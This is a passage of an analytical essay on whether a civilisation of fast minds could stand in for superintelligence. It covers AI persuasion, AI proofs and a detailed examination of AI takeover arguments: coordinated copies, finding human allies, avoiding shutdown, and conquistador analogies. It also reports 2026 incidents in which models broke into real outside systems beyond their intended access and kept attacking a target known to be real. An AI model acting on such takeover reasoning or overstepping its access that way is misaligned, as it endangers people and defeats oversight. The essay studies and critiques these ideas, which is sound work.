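Mathematics has almost no physical delays, because mathematicians need no laboratory and a computer can check their proofs, as with the Navier–Stokes proof. If a civilisation of fast minds made overnight progress in any field, it would probably be mathematics.

Software is similar as long as the work consists of writing and testing code. But developing a new AI model also requires experiments, which can be delayed by a shortage of chips, as in TasteVal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the weakest-link argument to AI research. If machines take over some tasks but only people can do the rest, progress slows because people become the limiting factor.

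Persuasion may be quicker than one would expect of something that involves other people, because it needs no equipment and AI is already very good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and human persuaders discussed British political issues with volunteers by text. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, done paid research and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, volunteers could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

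The AI's advantage over human debaters in persuasion seems to come from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the experiments the number of claims predicted persuasion well. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

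This is one of the few direct measurements of what faster thinking and writing add when everything else stays the same. It also suggests that an AI that replies in under a second would gain almost nothing from replying in a millionth of a second, because the other person needs about a minute to read 294 words. More speed would help only if the AI used it to plan better replies or talk to more people.

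The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's advantage in raising donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A civilisation that wanted to permanently change opinion in a country would probably need to keep talking to people and have them keep reading.

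## The argument that such a civilisation could overpower humanity

A civilisation that could out-argue people and out-plan their laboratories might also be able to take power from them. Yudkowsky's story ends this way, and Amodei's national security adviser has to prepare for the possibility. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The civilisation has a very large number of members, each at least as able as a skilled human.
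2. They think much faster than people do.
3. They can affect the outside world, for example through the internet or through people who work for them.
4. They work together towards an aim that conflicts with human interests.
5. Nobody of similar strength opposes them.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should probably accept that the civilisation could defeat humanity. The thought experiment makes this inference easier to believe but gives no evidence for the premises.

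Some of the premises have outside support. Estimates of how many AI agents companies could run by 2027 reach into the hundreds of millions, agents already finish some kinds of work several times faster than people, and many have internet access. The premises that the minds share an aim and face no equal opponent have much less support. Yudkowsky assumes that his humans share an aim and that their captors suspect nothing, and Amodei leaves his geniuses' motives open.

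The premise about a common aim also claims both that the members agree with each other and that what they agree on is bad for people. Fifty million loyal assistants would satisfy only the first claim, while the same number of selfish rivals might each want something harmful but never act together.

### Three hundred million ordinary workers

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, published the best-known version of the argument that doesn't assume AIs are smarter than humans. His essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) supposes that AI systems have roughly human abilities and that, "for some weird reason", people keep building ones that coordinate to overthrow humanity. By defeat he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves why they would want to do so for later essays.

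Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose that training the first AI able to do any remote job takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. This is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

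The calculation doesn't assume that the copies think faster than humans, so the argument doesn't need the second premise if there are enough of them. Karnofsky asks people who doubt that AIs without bodies could be dangerous to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about the AIs.

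Unlike a civilisation on another planet, AIs run on computers that people own, in buildings that people can enter, so people could switch them off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects them to find human allies and obtain property where they would be safe from shutdown before building up enough strength to win. Each of these steps takes time in the outside world and gives people a chance to notice, so his conclusion depends on how long the AIs could hide what they were doing.

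Karnofsky thinks people would be at risk even if they ran only a few AIs. As long as anyone can rent large amounts of computing power, one AI that escaped could make many copies of itself. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

Another common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so each will keep the others in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs are all on the same side, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. He also expects some warning signs, but points out that people in revolutions can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together.

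Both replies assume that AIs coordinate. In a footnote, Karnofsky suggests that they could email each other, which explains how they might communicate but not why they would agree. His essay makes a good case that a takeover would not require minds beyond human level, but it leaves open how likely AIs are to act together.

### A hundred thousand von Neumanns

Ten years earlier, the computer engineer Wei Dai had described a similar workforce as something a well-meaning group might want to build. In *Modest Superintelligences* (2012), he supposed that an intelligence explosion is impossible and asked what people could still achieve by copying one great scientist, John von Neumann. He imagined three stages, the last two of which use whole brain emulations, which are computer copies of a working brain.

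| Stage | Members | Speed | Person-years of thinking in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 human clones | Human | 100,000 |
| 2 | 10 billion emulations | 10 times human | 100 billion |
| 3 | 10²⁰ emulations | 1,000 times human | 10²³ |

The second stage would do 20 times as much thinking as Amodei's country of 50 million at its top speed. Dai thought that a nation that built even the first stage would have a reasonable chance of an "insurmountable lead" in the technologies that matter most. He put the cost at about $100 billion, or $10 million per clone, but at that price per clone the full 100,000 would cost $1 trillion.

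Clones would also be less impressive than the original. Suppose von Neumann's ability was one in a billion, which is about six standard deviations above average, and that genes and everything else each contributed half of his advantage. A typical clone would inherit only the genetic half, or three standard deviations. That is a level about one person in 740 reaches. If the non-genetic half of the variation has a standard deviation of √½ ≈ 0.71, a clone would need to be

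3 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 4.2

standard deviations luckier than average to match von Neumann, and only about one in 100,000 would be. An emulation does not have this problem, and neither does a copy of an AI model, because both keep everything the original learned.

Dai expected clones with the same upbringing to have similar values and therefore to coordinate well. He also planned to indoctrinate them from birth. One reader warned of the "young male rebel effect", and another asked what would happen if the clones decided that only their own values mattered. The second worry is more serious for the takeover argument because it describes a completely united group that is no longer on its creators' side. The more alike the clones are, the less likely any of them would be to object.

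### Cortés and his allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) criticises the idea that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He uses three historical cases in which a small group defeated a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire, which had several million people, within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, took control of important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

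Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains these conquests, since the Spanish had no weapon that left the Aztecs helpless, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. He guesses that the rest was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as persuading people to obey. A conqueror wins a small victory, gains allies, and uses them to win a larger one.

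In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the conquistadors in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* as a case where relatively small advantages brought dominance. But if 99% of the army was local, it is misleading to say that a few superior people defeated millions.

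Historians now make the same criticism. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards beat massive empires. The books describe alliances in which each side had its own reasons for fighting. The Tlaxcalans, for example, joined Cortés because he was useful against their Aztec enemies. One of the historians, Stefan Rinke, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger Mesoamerican war. The Publishers Weekly review of Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* calls the conquest in many respects "a civil war between natives".

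Scholars disagree about how much disease contributed to Cortés's victory. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) reports that 5 to 8 million people died in the smallpox epidemic of 1519 to 1520. *Emergence of epidemic diseases*, a medical review, calls smallpox the "pivotal factor" in the victory. The historians whom Dyck reviews give more weight to alliances than to disease and technology, though ICT News reports that Restall's explanation includes disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies, so its effect on the balance of the war is hard to judge.

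Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three history books. He points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. This is a fair reply for the Indian Ocean, but Afonso wanted only to hold ports, and the two conquests of whole empires both happened during epidemics. The conquistadors are therefore weak evidence that a small advantage in planning is enough by itself.

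The conquests of Cortés and Pizarro are better evidence about unity. Cortés was defying his superiors and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo suggests the conquistadors were united "in the ways that mattered", but this explains little unless those ways can be specified in advance. Still, the Aztecs' enemies had far less in common than fifty million copies of one AI would. The history suggests that the argument could use a weaker fourth premise, since a temporary alliance may be enough, and a weaker fifth, since an apparently stronger opponent may be divided.

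Kokotajlo thinks an AI takeover might look like a conflict between groups of people, in which those with AI advisers defeat those without and the advisers somehow end up in charge. Many of their human allies would presumably think, as the Tlaxcalans did of the Spanish, that they were using a powerful newcomer for their own purposes. The comparison fails in one important way, because people run the computers and supply the electricity that AI depends on, while the Aztecs did not build the Spanish ships or feed the conquistadors from the start. People have also had decades of stories to make them suspicious of AI.

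### Would copies share an aim?

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of AI instances as a single AI if the instances work towards the same end and do not seriously compete. This convenient definition avoids the question of whether copies would agree, and leaves open whether 50 million copies of a real model would count as one AI or as 50 million.

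Copies of an AI with the same character can still want different things. If two identical people each want the last seat on a plane, only one of them can get it. If each copy wants to finish its own customer's project, copies working for rival companies will compete for the same computers. Copies would share an aim more reliably if they all cared about some state of the world, such as how many people are healthy, regardless of which copy brought it about.

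Even copies with competing aims might cooperate more easily than people. Suppose two agents must each decide, without talking, whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent facing a stranger does better by betraying, whatever the stranger does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But an agent that knows it is facing an exact copy of itself, in exactly the same situation, can expect the copy to make the same decision. The only possible results are then 3 points each or 1 each, so it should cooperate.

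This reasoning is weaker for copies that have had different experiences. If one copy had spent a month advising a hospital and another a month advising an army, neither could be sure the other would still reason the same way. The reasoning also doesn't establish what the copies would cooperate on. If a model firmly refuses to harm people, its copies can expect each other to refuse, which would make a conspiracy against people harder to start. Vaid's experiments fit this, since copies of some models readily followed a teammate's bad example while Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

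*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a 2023 forum post, drew the objection that AI systems handle one request at a time and then forget it, so a copy would not know enough about the others to conspire with them. That described much software in 2023 reasonably well, but the objection is less convincing for the agents of 2026, which can work for days and read records that other agents have left.

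### Rival AIs and human allies

*A Common-Sense Case* argues that people would fail if they tried to play AIs off against each other, even if different companies had built the AIs with different aims and the AIs disliked each other more than they disliked us. Its analogy is a tribe whose land two rival industrial nations both want. A clever member of the tribe offers to help each nation against the other. But the two nations talk to each other much more often than either talks to the tribe, and they understand each other's history. They see through the plan and use it to bargain with each other, until they reach a deal that leaves the tribe out.

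Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that two AIs could agree to respect each other's possessions without respecting ours, just as a farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation as a thief. They expect that AIs will be able to make deals that people could not join, for instance by inspecting each other's minds to check that a promise is sincere, or by jointly building a new AI that both trust. These would be great advantages, but nobody has shown that AIs can do either reliably. At present, an AI's developers have much better access to its internals than a rival company's AI does.

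The first commenter on *A Common-Sense Case* objects that it answers a weak version of the opposing view. The commenter argues that some AIs will be at least partly on humanity's side and could ally with people, as the democracies allied in the Second World War. The commenter adds that colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that local peoples' choice of ally greatly affected how they fared. The author asked in response how often the colonised ended up better off. Both points seem right. Rivalry between powerful groups can give a weaker group more choices, but it often leaves that group worse off than if neither power had come.

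*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) makes the related point that the checks in the American constitution work only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. The post also gives the more hopeful example of cats, which have had considerable success in getting humans to feed them and even pay for their medical care. Cats managed this without understanding human politics, but their position depends on people happening to like them. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same of animals' legal protections.

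Whether a larger number of different AIs makes people safer depends partly on how independent they are. *The Polarity Problem* imagines that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others and each is equally likely to win, people have a 10% chance of a good result. If 50 independent AIs survive, the chance that at least one is on humanity's side is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

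On average, however, only five of the 50 models would have the right values, and the other 45 might combine against them. Running more copies of one model does not improve the odds, because the copies all share the same values. With fifty million copies, there is still a 90% chance that all of them have the wrong values.

Many takeover stories assume that one AI will win outright. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes this view, in which the values people initially give the winner decide almost everything that follows. Current competition makes a single winner less obvious. In *AI 2027*, one company is far ahead in the American AI race, but the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a version in which the leader has two rivals only a month behind. Even then, power might not be balanced, because a month is a long lead for minds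 that think 100 times faster than people.

Rivalry also gives AIs a reason to act before they are ready. Suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity doubles every year, but the number of equally strong AIs that want to replace it triples. If it must defeat humanity and then win an equal contest against those rivals, its overall chance of success falls by a third every year. It would do best to try immediately, even at very poor odds, so we should expect many failed attempts before any success. Waiting would be better if its chance of defeating humanity grew faster than the number of rivals, or if the AIs could form a lasting alliance.

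### Equals who end up with a ruler

A civilisation whose members begin as equals may not stay that way. Imagine a million minds, all equally brilliant, that bear each other no ill will and simply want to go on existing and improving. They share a fixed supply of computing power. One of them happens to use its share slightly better than the rest and spends the gain on acquiring more. If the ratio of its share to everyone else's grows by 10% a year, it will control half of the total after about

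ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.1) ≈ 145 years.

If those are years of thinking at 100 times human speed, this takes less than a year and a half on the calendar.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent this. The leader might see that it was harming the others and, eventually, the variety of ideas it learned from, yet still benefit from continuing because the others would suffer first. The rest could agree to limit how much computing power anyone may hold, and each would have some reason to accept the limit, since none of them knows who will get ahead. But a leader could then seek an advantage in something the limit does not cover, such as better data or influence over those who write the rules.

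The example depends on each mind caring about its own survival and improvement, which is a mild form of the selfishness it is meant to exclude. If all the members cared only about a shared goal, they would not mind which of them held the computers. The example also assumes that a lead keeps growing, although in many real fields imitators catch up. It does show that good intentions and high intelligence don't guarantee equality, so a civilisation that begins with many aims might later act only on those of one member, and what happened to people outside it would then depend on what that member wanted.

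### The incidents of 2026

In his essay, Karnofsky predicted "scattered incidents" in which AI systems cause trouble without leading the world to stop using them. Several happened in 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

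These incidents are good evidence for the premise about access to the world, because they show that AI agents can get into systems that nobody meant them to reach. They are much weaker evidence that such agents would want to rule. Anthropic concluded that its models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued their assigned tasks. It found no attempt to hide what they had done in these four cases.

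The lack of hostility is only partly reassuring. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario from one of its own tests, a Claude model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful, so it could apparently recognise the harm and still carry on with the task. A civilisation of such minds might come into conflict with people without deciding to oppose them, if enough people gave its members tasks that required the same computers, money or territory.

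Most of the incidents also involved agents working on a single test, so they provide little evidence about how AIs act together. The exception is the swarm of OpenAI agents that Amodei described, but there is no sign that these agents recruited AIs from other companies or had plans that would outlast their shared task.

Incidents like these would occur in Karnofsky's scenario, but also in a future where AI agents are merely careless and developers gradually learn to control them, so the incidents are weak evidence for one over the other. It would be much stronger evidence for the takeover argument if agents finished their tasks and then kept working together on something nobody had assigned, especially if they came from different developers.

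## Whether a fast civilisation can stand in for a mind far above ours

The humans in "That Alien Message" escape, so many readers conclude that a superintelligence in the same position would escape too. This is a lower-bound argument, which holds that a superintelligence could do anything the imagined civilisation could do. It lets people reason about a mind they cannot picture, but it can't show what a superintelligence would be unable to do. The civilisation and the superintelligence may also differ in speed or numbers.

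### What follows from a lower bound

The argument rests on the assumption that a superintelligence could achieve anything the civilisation could in the same position. But if the civilisation could not achieve something, the superintelligence might still be able to, so we cannot infer the superintelligence's limits from the civilisation's.

A limit on a fast civilisation may not apply to a superintelligence. On the assumptions used earlier, a new drug would take 11 years even if a fast civilisation did all the thinking almost instantly. But that estimate assumes an ordinary drug and the usual trials. A superintelligence might design a drug so effective that a short trial was enough, or invent a way of testing it that no gifted human would think of.

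Some failures of a fast civilisation would also be failures of a mind far above ours, because they don't depend on who is thinking. For example, three frames of a falling apple fit both Newton's theory and Einstein's, so no mind could tell from them which is right. We can conclude this from the evidence alone, without imagining a civilisation.

The assumption that *C* lies inside *S* can also be false. Bostrom's quality superintelligence only has to be as fast as a human. One such mind might be able to hold only one conversation at a time, while Amodei's country could teach fifty million people at once. The argument therefore applies only to a superintelligence with roughly the same speed, number of copies and access to the world as the civilisation. This seriously weakens conclusions drawn from Yudkowsky's story, in which humanity thinks about 60 billion times faster than its captors. A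 slower superintelligence would have to make up the difference by thinking better, and the story gives no way to estimate how much speed better thinking can replace.

### A thousand years of being a dog

Vinge argued that more speed does not turn one kind of mind into another. He imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would "add up to any human insight". Most people would say no. If humans are to a superintelligence as dogs are to humans, a civilisation of fast humans would also miss what the superintelligence understands, however much time the civilisation had.

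Adding more minds does not always make up for the limits of each one. No dog has ever come up with fractions, although the world has about 700 million dogs, which together gain about 700 million years of experience each year. Amodei's country of geniuses would gain less than that at ten times human speed.

But dogs differ from us in language as well as intelligence, and they cannot tell each other what they have learned. People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, and they probably had no fractions either. They lacked writing, a notation for numbers, and thousands of years of other people's work. The example may therefore show how little a mind achieves without language, which would not mean that a mind could be as far above ours as ours is above a dog's.

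Hutter thinks intelligence above the human level is probably possible. Humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, although nobody can say exactly what the difference is. He sees no good reason why the series should stop at humans, but he cannot rule out that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals.

### Whether any thought is out of reach

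The physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could be as far above ours as ours is above a dog's. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people can explain anything that has an explanation. According to the forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he expects an AI to be a "universal explainer" too, and so not qualitatively different from a person.

An adding machine can only add, but any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough memory and time. Once a machine can store and follow arbitrary instructions, only its memory and speed are left to improve. Deutsch thinks people made a similar jump when they became able to form and criticise explanations. If he is right, the imagined civilisation leaves nothing out, because its members could eventually work through any thought that a superintelligence could have.

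The usual reply is that the whole difficulty lies in the condition "enough memory and time". Kelly notes on The Technium that all computation is equivalent only if memory and time are unlimited, and that no real machine has unlimited amounts of either. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) adds that two computers can both be universal in theory and still differ enormously in what they can do. A participant in a forum discussion argues that a limit on memory also limits which theories a mind can hold, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality.

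People can overcome some of these limits by writing things down. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper. A defender of Deutsch who writes as alanf goes further and argues that once people know how to build AIs, memory and processor speed will no longer limit what people can understand.

To see how much time paper and patience might require, suppose that a superintelligence is a program like today's language models, with a trillion weights. To produce one token, it needs about a trillion multiplications. A person who did one every ten seconds would take

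10¹² × 10 seconds ≈ 317,000 years

per token. If fifty million geniuses shared the work and each ran at 100 times human speed, they would need about 33 minutes, ignoring the time they would spend passing results to each other. A paragraph of 200 tokens would take them over four days.

Even then, the geniuses would be following rules, like the man in Searle's Chinese room, and might not understand the paragraph. One participant in the discussion says that as a small child they knew enough arithmetic to learn the symbol manipulation behind any computation, but would have had no idea why they were doing it.

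The civilisation could run the program on a computer instead, but then it would have built a superintelligence. Anyone who imagined the civilisation to avoid describing such a mind would still have to describe one.

Universal minds can also differ in how well they find explanations. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch whether anyone could have created the theory of quantum computing, given that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey. People at that level may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. Poor schooling could explain much of these low scores, but two minds of the same general kind can clearly differ a great deal in what they work out in a lifetime.

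### Following a thought and finding it

An idea can be far harder to find than to understand. Suppose a discovery combines three of 10,000 known results, and checking whether a combination leads anywhere takes ten minutes. There are about 167 billion such combinations. Amodei's country does 5 billion person-years of thinking a year at its top speed, so it could try them all in about five and a half hours. If the discovery combined five results instead, there would be about 8 × 10¹⁷ combinations, and trying them all would take the country about 3,200 years.

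A mind better at judging which combinations are promising could skip nearly all the others. Genewein and colleagues argue similarly that, in AI research, adding computing power to brute-force search fails for chess and almost every other problem beyond toy examples, and that most breakthroughs have come from better ways of deciding where to look.

Vinge and Deutsch could therefore both be partly right. People may be able to follow any thought, but there may be some they would never find in any realistic amount of time. For a planner, these would be almost as far out of reach as fractions are for a dog. But nobody knows how many important discoveries are like this, and the civilisation would do much better than trying every combination, because gifted people have a sense of where to look.

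### Two proofs from late 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude in about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running four separate checks, all without errors.

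A person could in principle check the proof too, but at ten seconds a line it would take about 24 years of full-time work. Five days after the release, other researchers at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed the same kind of checks and would take about five weeks to read at that rate. Much of the original length therefore came from careless writing. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge's guess that most of the original proof is unnecessary.

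Mathematicians do not yet fully understand the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has used several AI systems to write a 265-page guide, but it relies on thirteen statements that it does not fully prove. Mathematicians had been studying the proof for only days at that point, so their understanding may improve quickly.

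The fact that people can check the proof does not show that they would soon have found it. Because a computer has confirmed each step, we know that no single step is beyond human ability. But finding a proof also requires choosing the steps, which can be far harder than confirming that each one follows from earlier ones. RSA encryption relies on a similar difference, since multiplying two large primes is far easier than factoring their product.

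There is a little evidence about when people would otherwise have proved the hypothesis. On the day of Alpöge's release, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, published a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, a Stanford researcher who had worked on it for over a decade without using AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been examining the draft for months and thought it looked good so far. IANS (2026) reported the next day that mathematicians using AI had found problems in the draft, which Masullo would have to fix before anyone could accept it. If he can fix them, people were about to prove the hypothesis anyway; if not, the draft is little evidence of how close they were.

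Experts expected a much longer wait. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said the problem needed something beyond the AI of the time, and guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Zador recalls this prediction in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* and adds that Tao had earlier expected such a problem to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

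As far as mathematicians can tell, the Riemann proof uses no new type of mathematics. On the day of its release, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it seemed to draw on the full power of modern work in two advanced areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof spanned the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two fields. Zador compares this to the way Deep Blue beat Kasparov, by searching further than any person could.

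If this comparison is right, the proof looks like something the imagined civilisation could have produced. A large group of good mathematicians who had read everything in every field, and had centuries to try combinations, might well have found the same route. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, considers the proof the moment when AI overtook humans in mathematics. AI could have done so without being different in kind from human minds, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a method that a person could carry out by hand. Alpöge also guided much of the work, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone.

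The second proof came on 2 December 2026 and is very different in size. It concerns operators, which are rules that turn each point of a space into another point while respecting addition and scaling. In a space with complex coordinates and a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator keeps the points of some line through the origin on that line. The invariant subspace problem is whether something similar is always true in a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, for operators that stretch nothing by more than some fixed factor. The part whose points stay within it may be larger than a line, but it can't be the whole space.

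An internal version of Claude constructed an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the computer version of the proof from scratch and running it through three independent checkers, all of which accepted it.

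The paper is five pages long and specialists can read it in an afternoon, yet they had failed to find the answer for decades. This supports the idea that a great many discoveries are within human reach but have not been found. A civilisation of fast minds could make many of them. But short proofs may be rare among an astronomical number of short failures, so the length of this one is a poor guide to how long people would have needed to find it.

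Both proofs are also examples of AI work that people can check. If an AI had an idea that nobody could break down into steps a person could follow, mathematicians would have no proof to examine and might not recognise the idea at all.

### Is the country of geniuses a superintelligence?

In 2026 a critic started an argument on an internet forum by claiming that Amodei probably does not believe in superintelligence. The critic defined that belief as thinking that intelligence above the human level would bring large further gains in the ability to change the world, and that people could build it. The critic thought Amodei's descriptions of what the country of geniuses would achieve were too modest for someone who believed both.

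Others replied that a country of geniuses is obviously a superintelligence. One quoted several definitions, including Bostrom's, and pointed out that they all require a mind much smarter than ours, but not one that transforms the world within months. By those definitions, Amodei believes in superintelligence but expects less from it. The critic answered that "superintelligence" was a loose label for several beliefs, including that a vastly smarter mind could get round obstacles that seem fundamental to us, for example by developing advanced nanotechnology in much less than a couple of decades.

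Amodei had told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he doubted a "Machine God" would achieve much more than 100 million geniuses could. He was talking about problems in biology, where somebody has to run the experiments and get medicines through the regulatory system. He accepted that the ceiling on useful intelligence is extremely high in chess and Go, but thought the real world limits it in many more ways.

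He also said that an AI that did not have to care about people could perhaps go to Mars and build its own society of automated factories. He wants to work out how AI can improve human society humanely, which limits how fast it can go. So part of his caution is about what AI should do, and he could still think it capable of much more.

Critics on the forum gave two reasons to think a Machine God would be far more effective. First, people with very similar brains differ greatly in ability, so, as Sotala argued about prediction, humans are unlikely to be close to the useful limit. Second, the known laws of physics fit on a postcard, so experiments may often be a way to avoid calculation. Another participant replied that the laws do not specify the starting point, so someone who knew all of physics and had unlimited computing power would still need to find out what a dog is before saying anything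 useful about one.

Amodei's argument is most convincing where slow experiments limit progress. If the country and the Machine God both have to wait five years for the same trial, either can stand in for the other. But this assumes that they would choose the same trial, and a better mind might choose a better one. In mathematics, where there are no experiments to wait for, his own remark about chess suggests that the country would be a poor substitute for the Machine God.

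### A bar set by organisations

In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid part of this argument by defining superintelligence by comparison with groups. They use AGI for a system about as capable as a median person at most mental tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything people do or care about.

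To make this concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using only the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better, and perhaps at least ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited technology they could build an ASI to solve the problem, and then nothing could ever outperform them.

Amodei's country would probably meet this standard. At ten times human speed, 30,000 geniuses could do ten years of thinking in one calendar year, and the country has enough of them to put that many on each of 1,600 problems at once. Genewein and colleagues would not object to calling the country a single ASI, because they allow an ASI to consist of millions of copies.

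Their definition makes the lower-bound argument automatically true for organisations of this size. But 30,000 experts do only 300,000 person-years of work in ten years, while Amodei's country does at least 500 million in one. A system could therefore qualify as an ASI and still achieve less than the country. The requirement to be ten times faster also cannot apply to every task. As the researchers note elsewhere, the physical world runs in real time, and no ASI could finish a ten-year study of ageing in one year if it had to wait for the participants to age.

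Genewein and colleagues considered a stricter test, which a system would pass if adding a large group of humans made no difference to its results. They rejected it partly because readers might conclude that people had become useless, even though people would still have to decide which results were worth having. This test comes closer to Vinge's idea of a mind beyond ours. A system could outperform a research institute through speed and numbers alone, but if human experts could still improve its work, their thinking would add something useful that the system lacked.

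### If intelligence is not one quantity

All of this assumes that one mind can be far above another. Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, because intelligence has many dimensions and can't be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. He expects AI to produce many kinds of unfamiliar minds, each better than us at some things, and doubts that any one will be better at everything.

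Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, makes a narrower complaint. Following the psychologist Joel Michell, he says that something is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller amounts, as a two-metre plank is as long as two one-metre planks. IQ scores instead show how far a person is from the average, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Brock compares them to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which others they can scratch. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond about four times as hard as corundum.

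A serious reply to this goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he found that children's scores on different mental tests tended to be high or low together, and inferred that the tests have something in common. This pattern makes it reasonable to rank people roughly, but it does not provide a unit for measuring intelligence, and it might not hold for minds built differently.

Hutter and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, have proposed a single score that applies to any mind. Written out, the score of a mind *π* is

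Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

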